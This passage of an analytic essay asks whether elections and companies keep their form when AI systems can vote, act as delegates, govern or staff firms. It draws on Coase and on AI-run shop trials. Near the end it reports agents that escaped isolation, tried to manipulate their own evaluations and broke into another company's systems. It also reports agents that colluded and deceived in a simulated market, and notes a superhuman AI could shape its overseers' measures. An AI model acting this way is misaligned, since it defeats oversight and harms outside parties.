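Goldstein and Salib answer that the majority could then vote to tax or expropriate the ten, since a leader needs votes more than the owners' goodwill. They cite Norway, whose government has a lot of oil and still answers to its voters. But they assume that leaders still need votes to stay in power, which the disempowerment argument calls into question. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its economy still needs most of its people to work. Its success suggests that an established democracy can survive a windfall, but it is much weaker evidence that voters can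 keep their power once they have nothing to withhold.

People may also remain useful for longer than the argument assumes. Suppose an AI system earns £1,000 an hour designing drugs and could do a person's hour of bookkeeping in six minutes. Taking it off drug design for six minutes costs £100, so its owner would gain by paying a person anything less than that to do the bookkeeping. This works only while AI systems can't do all the valuable work available. Goldstein and Salib add that the effect could reverse if AI systems and people needed the same scarce resources, such as energy, to keep going.

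*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that states could lose their incentive to put citizens' interests first. It doubts that all humans would lose power unless AI systems pursued goals of their own, because the people who run the leading governments and AI companies could keep theirs. That outcome would still be bad for democracy, since elections are meant to prevent rule by a small group of owners and officials.

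### Voters that a company can copy

Goldstein and Salib argue that AI causes more trouble for elections than for markets. A trader using algorithms can already direct millions of transactions a day, and markets still function. But "one person, one vote" would stop working if AI systems could vote, because anyone with enough computing power could make many copies of them and tune their views.

Suppose a country with 40 million human voters also gave every AI system a vote, and running an AI system long enough to cast a ballot cost £5. A billionaire could match the entire human electorate for £200 million. The winner would owe office to that billionaire rather than to a broad coalition, and would have little reason to provide clean water or keep promises to the poor.

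Goldstein and Salib treat this as a new form of the tyranny of the majority. Constitutions deal with that problem by changing how votes count, as the US Senate does, or by preventing an ordinary majority from making some decisions, as the Bill of Rights does. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying a vote to AI systems that only carry out a person's wishes, because that person already has one. The law could cap the combined vote share of systems with their own preferences, limit how fast they reproduce, or require each new one to have somewhat random political views or basic liberal values. Many of these rules would have to be in the constitution so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them.

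Each remedy leaves a difficult problem. Denying votes to AI systems that serve someone else requires a way to identify them, and an owner who wanted extra votes would have an incentive to claim that obedient systems were independent. A cap on the AI share of the vote limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. If AI voters had 20 percent of the total vote and one company had made nearly all of them, its candidate would start with about 20 percent. A rival would then need 62.5 percent of the human vote to reach half of the total (0.625 × 80 = 50).

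Assigning AI voters their views at random would remove the incentive to make more of them, because a maker could not choose how they would vote. But someone has to set the odds of each view, and a party that set them in its own favour could gain an advantage for decades. Goldstein and Salib think all sides should prefer rules against such manipulation if it is expensive, has an uncertain outcome and could destroy the benefits of democracy for everyone. That suggests writing the rules before any party or company has a clear lead in making AI voters.

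The best remedy may also depend on whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally. Goldstein and Salib leave that question open, but either way they would rather give the vote to AI systems with values of their own than hand government over to a superintelligent AI.

If premise 5 is about present electoral rules, AI voters are a strong reason to reject it, because those rules weren't written for voters that anyone can copy. A superhuman reasoner could look for ways to cheat under each proposed rule before a country adopted it. The people who write the rules would still have to agree on who deserves a vote.

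### Delegates instead of representatives

AI systems might also vote on people's behalf, which would challenge the idea of an elected parliament. Schneier thinks parliaments arose because travel and communication were difficult. Those difficulties mostly disappeared decades ago, yet countries kept their parliaments, so the design must have other advantages or be hard to change. One advantage is saving voters time. In November 2024, Californians had ten statewide propositions to vote on, and the official guide ran to 128 pages.

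AI could save much of that time. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, describe a digital proxy that follows every issue and votes in real time according to a citizen's political preferences. They think it could make government more responsive if it does not erode people's democratic instincts.

Andrew Hall has tested early versions of such delegates, mostly on proposals that shareholders put to companies. In Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Hall and two colleagues describe an experiment with a class of thirty Stanford students. The students first voted on ten proposals without knowing what the survey was for. Each then trained an AI delegate by talking to it about their views. The delegates matched the students' votes 62 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for coin tosses.

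That is a poor result, but the delegates ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger ones would probably do better. The method of training may also matter. Two of the students' delegates got all ten votes right, which only about one in 120 would do if every delegate had a 62 percent chance of getting each vote right. One of those students had asked their delegate for the questions it expected to be hardest, and the other had told theirs to argue back.

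Random mistakes matter less in a large electorate than in a class. Suppose 60 percent of the public favour a measure, and each delegate independently has a 62 percent chance of voting as its owner would. The measure's share of the vote is then

0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.38 = 0.524.

With millions of voters, it would still pass, as it should. But the margin is now so small that it would fail if all the delegates shared a bias of three percentage points against it.

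If most people use the same few AI models, they will probably share those models' biases. Free Systems reports that AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read plenty of material from the party's website but very little from established newspapers. Campaigners could exploit such biases. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall imagines three AI systems controlling 80 percent of shareholders' votes. Anyone trying to win a vote could then study how those three systems respond to different wording instead of persuading millions of shareholders.

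It is less clear how easily wording sways a delegate. Hall gave one AI system the principles of ISS, a company that advises shareholders on how to vote, and tested it on 35 real proposals. It agreed with ISS on more than 90 percent of them. Rewriting proposals easily swayed a system without those instructions, but the one with them was much harder to sway. Hall reports one reversal, on a proposal about diversity at Disney, after adding a section that claimed major investors supported the idea. These results are more mixed than Hall's later summary, which said that small changes to a proposal could easily flip an AI system's recommendation. Detailed instructions seem to help, although small changes to them also changed the recommendations.

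A delegate's views may also drift as it works. In Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen found that agents given repetitive, grinding tasks were more likely to take on the persona of an aggrieved Marxist. According to the excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026), some differences appeared in only one of three models, and how the experimenters treated or paid the agents made no big difference. Still, a delegate that read council minutes all year might stop voting the way its owner had trained it to.

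The students' delegates also took part in a mock legislature, where each had 100 tokens to spend on deals. Many of them bribed delegates that already agreed with them. One voted against all of its owner's preferences without giving a clear reason. The delegates had learned which way their owners would vote, but mostly not how strongly the owners felt or what they would trade away, which are the things human legislators bargain over. The tokens were worth nothing, though, so the experiment is weak evidence of how delegates would bargain if something real were at stake.

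Hall regards drift, manipulation and companies' control of the models as design problems, and wants to work on them where mistakes do little harm. That seems a sensible way to find out whether AI delegates can do some of representatives' work. But Hall and colleagues raise a problem that better engineering may not solve. On many issues people don't yet know what they think, so a delegate has to work out what they would want, and it may replace their values with its own. The politician Edmund Burke told voters in 1774 that a representative owed them judgement as well as effort. Voters can dismiss a representative if they dislike that judgement, but they may not notice that they have adopted a delegate's judgement as their own.

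### Judging a more capable ruler

To decide whether to dismiss someone, people need to be able to tell how well that person has done. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To test what happens without that assumption, Rost imagines one superintelligent AI system with binding authority over a limited area, such as checking compliance with treaties. People could suspend or abolish its role and would have to renew it regularly.

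Central banks show how such authority works when abilities are comparable. Legislators can read a bank's minutes, question its officials and replace its leaders. If each of these checks independently had an even chance of exposing a serious failure, all three would miss it one time in eight. But if every check depended on legislators understanding the bank's work, and they had an even chance of understanding it, all three would fail together half the time. Rost expects checks on a superintelligent system to fail together in this way.

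Rost thinks better tools for understanding AI might solve much of the accountability problem, but two other problems are deeper. If no human can follow a system's reasoning, publishing it won't help citizens judge whether its reasons are acceptable. And if the system is better than people at everything, a legal right to overrule it may not give them real control. Rost thinks both problems call for new political theory rather than better institutional design.

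Rost judges an AI ruler by standards taken from democratic theory, and the obvious objection is that an AI was bound to fail them. Rost answers that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, which they would not if the test were rigged. This answer is only partly convincing, because people run all of those institutions. A test can give mixed results for human rulers and still be impossible for any other kind of ruler to pass.

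Rost argues mainly against AI rulers, which supports the preference for democracy. But the same reasoning could weaken one of the strongest arguments for democracy, that voters only need to notice when things are going badly. If an AI system were much more capable than its overseers, it could anticipate and shape the measures they use to judge it. If a government relied on such a system both to manage the economy and to report on it, voters might not learn of a failure until it was very large. Rival AI systems could check one another's figures, and Rost accepts that several systems with different goals might solve some of these problems.

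Democracies could also give up power by choice. A legislature that saw an AI system do well in one area might hand it another, and then another, with a proper vote each time. So far, courts have tried to keep such tools in an advisory role. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider a program's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, but could not let it determine the sentence. Judges can maintain that distinction as long as they can reach a decision of their own.

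Speed is a separate problem. In an interview posted by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries for human speeds will automatically work for AI. For example, a court that took a year to rule on an unlawful order might be too late if an AI workforce carried out the order in an afternoon.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

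William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested what societies should aim for as they approach such changes. MacAskill proposes "viatopia", a society that is well placed to steer itself towards a wonderful future but has not decided in advance what that future is. Its features include abundance, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and better collective decisions. Goldstein and Salib think most of this fits with liberal democracy. They object mainly to the threshold in MacAskill's formal definition, which could favour a coup over a democratic strategy even if the democratic strategy has a much higher expected value.

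The disagreement over the "long reflection" is more practical. Ord and MacAskill propose that humanity first make itself safe and then take time, perhaps centuries, to work out what a good future would be. Goldstein and Salib object that free societies don't stay the same for that long. At 3 percent annual growth, an economy grows to more than 350 times its size in 200 years. They ask whether a government would have to hold back growth, AI and the settlement of space to give people time to reflect.

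MacAskill's proposal may not require that much. In the passage Goldstein and Salib quote, he wants society to reflect before taking irreversible steps, such as locking in its values or settling space. A country could put off those steps while letting its economy grow. Democracies already make some decisions harder to take than others, and Goldstein and Salib themselves suggest constitutional limits on how fast AI systems reproduce. But a ban on settling space would require nearly every capable country to agree and keep its word for centuries, and a government strong enough to enforce it could itself be dangerous.

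Another version would have a superintelligent AI system do the reflecting, perhaps completing millions of years of human thought in an hour. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if people rejected its conclusions. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal. They suspect the system might change little if it could only argue its case in public like anyone else, because people might find its ideas too strange.

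MacAskill and other philosophers also worry that powerful AI could lock in one set of values permanently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that this would be technically possible if a single institution had uncontested military and economic power. Goldstein and Salib reply that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, rights and separate branches of government make one less likely. Their reply is a good reason to protect those limits on power, but it gives little reason to expect them to hold, because AI soldiers and officials could overcome them.

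Goldstein and Salib also doubt that lock-in would undermine their case. They measure welfare by how far people get what they want, and they think markets and democracy can serve even selfish people well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disagrees. He thinks a good future needs at least some powerful people who are trying to make it good. This disagreement matters for anyone who cannot vote or buy things, such as farm animals. If citizens didn't care how these animals lived, a well-run democracy could go on mistreating them indefinitely.

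## Whether companies keep their form when AI does the work

Companies depend on facts about people as much as elections do. Managers can follow only a few things at once, employees take years to train, and a good engineer can leave for a rival. Whether premise 5 holds for business depends on which features of a company exist because of these limits and which would be useful no matter who did the work.

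### Why companies exist and where they stop growing

In a market, people tend to go where the pay is better, but inside a company, a worker changes departments because a manager says so. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Coase (1937) asked why anyone needs managers if prices already coordinate the economy.

His answer was that using the market has a cost. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each job. An employer makes one contract with each worker, who agrees to follow instructions within certain limits in return for a wage. A hotel that employs a cook for a year, for example, doesn't have to bargain over every breakfast. Such a contract is especially useful when the employer doesn't yet know what the work will be.

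Coase argued that managing gets harder as a company grows, which is why one company doesn't run the whole economy despite how much companies save. Managers of a larger company have more places and more kinds of work to follow, so they make more mistakes about where to use people and money. A company stops growing when handling one more task internally would cost as much as buying it from outside.

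New technology can change both costs. Coase thought the telephone would tend to make companies larger, because it made distant branches easier to manage. But he added in a footnote that it would make them smaller if it reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of organizing work inside the company.

The same goes for AI. Suppose a furniture maker needs 400 tasks done, and finding, bargaining with and checking a supplier costs £200 per task. Managing tasks internally costs £2 for the first, £4 for the second and so on, so the *n*th costs £2*n*. The company keeps 100 tasks, because the hundredth costs £200 to manage, and buys the other 300. AI could change this in several ways:

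| | Cost of managing the *n*th task | Cost of buying a task | Tasks kept inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £2*n* | £200 | 100 |
| Both costs halve | £1*n* | £100 | 100 |
| Managing falls by half, buying by 80% | £1*n* | £40 | 40 |
| Managing falls by 80%, buying by half | £0.40*n* | £100 | 250 |

If managing the *n*th task costs *a* × *n* and buying a task from outside costs *m*, the company keeps *m*/*a* tasks in-house. It grows only if AI cuts the cost of managing by a larger percentage than the cost of buying. Coordination becomes cheaper whether the company grows, shrinks or stays the same size, so a company that shrinks may still be gaining from AI.

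### Staff that a company can copy

Patel, who imagines companies with only AI workers and managers, gives reasons to expect the cost of managing to fall a long way.

Copying AI workers would remove most of the cost of hiring and training each one. A company with one excellent AI engineer could run a million copies and pay only for the computing. It could also afford far more training, since £10 million spread over a million copies is £10 each. If a small team had worked well together, the company could copy the whole team.

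Much of a large company's hierarchy exists because one person can attend to only so much. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 people, so the company needs some 30,000 middle managers. Reports also lose detail on the way up. If each of five layers passed on 90 percent of the important information it received, only 59 percent would reach the chief executive. Patel imagines copies of an AI chief executive doing the middle managers' work and merging what they learn into a central model. The company would save the managers' salaries and lose much less information.

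A company could also spend more computing on difficult decisions. Patel thinks extra computing for an AI chief executive might be worth $100 billion a year to Google, because a single strategic decision can gain or lose billions. The extra computing would reduce the mistakes that, in Coase's account, limit a company's size. Smaller, specialised copies could do the routine work cheaply.

Companies spend money on bonuses, audits and supervision because employees have aims of their own. Patel argues that copies of one AI system would all work for the company's profits. They also wouldn't take their skills to a competitor. General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers, but it can't get Tesla's self-driving software that way.

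Patel thinks the most profound difference is that AI companies could evolve. A successful human company can't reproduce because it consists of particular people, but a company made of software could copy itself into a new industry. If so, the selection argument in premise 2 may describe AI companies better than human ones. The best-managed company in the Indian textile trial stayed at one plant because there was no trusted relative to run another. Copies of a trusted AI manager would have removed that limit.

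All of this would help even if each AI worker were no smarter than a good human one. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, points out that human companies do best at work that divides into many human-sized pieces. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity. Better reasoning might therefore let a company do things that no number of ordinary employees could.

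Copying has a serious drawback, though, because copies make the same mistakes. Suppose a chain has 1,000 branches, and each manager has a 5 percent chance of making a ruinous decision this year. If the managers are people who decide independently, about 50 branches fail. If they are copies of one AI system in similar situations, the average is also 50, but there is a 95 percent chance that no branch fails and a 5 percent chance that they all do. The chain could reduce this risk by using several different models, but they would be harder to merge.

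### Cheaper bargaining

*The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, looks at the other side of Coase's comparison, the cost of using the market. Learning prices, negotiating terms and checking that people keep to a contract are expensive mostly because they take people's time. An AI agent could do all this cheaply, and with many suppliers at once. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what companies make and what they buy. Coase's reasoning implies that companies will get smaller if bargaining costs fall faster than management costs. The furniture maker might give up its own drivers and have an agent collect quotes from forty hauliers every morning.

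Shahidi and colleagues leave superintelligence aside, so their argument doesn't cover Patel's most capable companies. They also describe ways AI could make markets harder to use. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers may get so many applications that it becomes harder to pick a good candidate. Sellers may respond to clever shopping agents by making prices harder to compare. Price differences largely persisted after the internet arrived, although many economists had expected it to make prices nearly uniform.

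Anthropic's *Project Deal* shows how AI might make bargaining cheap enough for deals so small that most people wouldn't pay a human to negotiate them. Claude agents bought and sold goods for Anthropic's staff, who could neither advise them nor approve the deals once trading began. The French-language article *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that 69 employees took part and that the agents made 186 deals worth $4,000 in total, or about $21 each.

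But some agents did much better than others, and the participants couldn't tell. A company that bought most of its work through such agents might be overpaying without knowing it. The trial also involved colleagues trading simple goods. Coase thought companies were most useful when a buyer can't say in advance exactly what the seller should do, and the trial provides little evidence about how agents would do in that situation.

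### Shops and start-ups under AI management

The closest things to Patel's companies so far are small businesses that AI agents have run as experiments. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom run by a Claude agent named Claudius. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling things at a loss. With newer models and better tools, it largely stopped having loss-making weeks. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure and check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

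Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, which helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It had many of Claudius's weaknesses, because both ran on the same underlying model. If a company replaced its middle managers with copies of its staff, the managers might miss the same things the staff did.

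Andon Labs, the start-up that built the shop with Anthropic, has since run larger tests. In one, it leased a store in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the store was down $62,000 after four months. Rent probably explains about half of that. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the store, and did nothing about 27 late arrivals.

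A Gemini agent had similar trouble running a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports sales of $5,700 in about the first month and spending of more than $16,000, some of it on setup. The agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as tinned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu. An Andon Labs staff member thought it had lost track of its earlier orders.

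In December 2026 Andon Labs published results for stronger models, which had to invent their own businesses. On the page for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, one that offered same-day funeral programmes shows two sales and a loss of $503. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the overall results for three models, each of which ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece:

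| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. Three days is too short to judge a new business, and many human founders would also have spent more on advertising than they earned by then. Still, only 1.7 percent of clicks on Fable's adverts led to sales, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business with human managers.

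AI is improving so quickly that these losses are weak evidence of what companies run by AI could do in a few years. In late 2024 every model failed at running a simulated vending machine business, but by May 2025 Claude Opus 4 had beaten the human benchmark. Andon Labs' current version of the simulation lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, according to Epoch AI's page on *Vending-Bench 2*. In the real shops, the agents could advertise for staff and find suppliers. They were worse at refusing requests and keeping track of past decisions, which are a large part of a manager's job.

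### Teams of agents

Patel's companies would need thousands of agents to work together. The clearest evidence that they can comes from OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, which Törnberg (2026) describes in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks, and achieved things that isolated agents probably could not have. But they also tried to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out about the tests.

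This counts against Patel's assumption that AI workers would have no aims except the company's. The agents cooperated very well, but partly for purposes OpenAI had not chosen. Competing agents in a simulated vending market also colluded and deceived, starting with Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*. Deception then declined in Opus 4.8, after Anthropic adjusted its training, so better training can reduce the problem. Poor coordination is a different risk, as when Andrew Hall's self-governing agents wrote a long constitution and did almost no work.

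Törnberg argues that the rules between agents will matter as well as the quality of each agent, and takes seven principles from research on human institutions. Several would suit an AI company with little change: those who produce work shouldn't also judge it, people should be able to challenge decisions, and there should be rewards for finding errors after approval. In Anthropic's shop, procedures and a separate agent for custom merchandise helped more than a boss did, which fits this pattern.

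Other arrangements rely on facts about people. Employees cooperate partly because a bad reputation follows them from job to job, while an operator can delete an agent with a bad record and start a copy under a new name. If five employees independently approve a contract, that is some evidence that it's sound, but approval from five copies of one model may be no better evidence than approval from one. Törnberg therefore recommends reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. Identifiable people or organisations would be responsible for what agents do.

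Törnberg wants researchers to test these proposals by putting matched groups of agents to work under different rules. A company staffed by AI agents could do the same. It could give one project to twenty identical teams, each with a different chain of command, and keep the arrangement that worked best. Human companies can't run this test because their staff differ and remember the last reorganisation. Premise 3, that institutions need slow trials in the real world, is therefore weaker for a company's internal organisation than for a constitution, although customers would still have to decide whether they wanted the product.

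### Owners, victims and rivals

Some of a company's problems would remain even if it employed no people. Patel expects the gap between what managers and shareholders know to widen, because the AI systems in charge would know everything about the business while shareholders would know as little as they do now. Bonuses would be of little use, because AI systems don't work for money. Holmstrom's team problem would mostly disappear, since agents don't dislike effort and a log can record what each one did. But the owners would still have to find out whether the agents' work served their aims. The corporation would need a board that can dismiss its managers at least as much as it does now, and the board would probably need AI auditors built on a different model from the managers'.

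Someone also has to pay for damage. At the San Francisco store, Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the staff, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). In law it is an ordinary business, though an AI manages it. Shahidi and colleagues write that it is still contested whether liability should fall on the people who rely on an agent or on the companies that develop or deploy it. A 2024 European Union directive extends product liability to software and its updates.

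The rules on who pays for agents' mistakes will affect how large companies become, as well as the people they harm. Coase noticed that a sales tax encourages companies to grow because it applies to purchases between companies but not to the same work done inside one. If a company had to pay for its own agents' mistakes but not for its contractors', it would have a reason to contract out its most dangerous work.

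Limited liability also becomes easier to abuse when AI companies can be copied at little cost. Suppose an owner sets up 1,000 AI companies with $1,000 each, and one of them does $200,000 of damage. The victims can recover only $1,000, although the owner has $999,000 in the others. If a single company held all the money, it could pay in full. The law could deal with this by requiring insurance or by making whoever operates the agents pay the rest. Either way, a rule that helped thousands of strangers fund a railway would need to change for owners who can start companies with almost no effort.

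Competitors will have AI workers too. If every furniture maker can rent the same AI designer, none of them gains an advantage, and customers get much of the benefit through lower prices. Patel expects companies to compete instead on data and knowledge that others can't copy, which would favour those that already have many customers. He doesn't think one company would inevitably take over the economy. A company's plans can drift away from what people want. Profits and losses in a market show when this has happened, but a company without rivals would lose much of that check.

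### A better corporation or a different institution

I think companies would most likely keep a familiar legal form but become very different inside. Legal personality, transferable shares and investor ownership help people pool capital, which an AI company would still need to buy computing power. Premise 5 looks fairly strong for these features but weak for layers of middle managers, performance pay and long training, which exist because of the human limits that Patel's mechanisms would remove.

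The corporation would become a different institution if the law let AI systems own companies, or if short contracts between agents replaced most companies. It could also change without any new law, if neither shareholders nor the board could understand what the AI managers were doing. The managers would then decide what the company did, even if shareholders still elected a board every year and the board still had the right to dismiss the managers.
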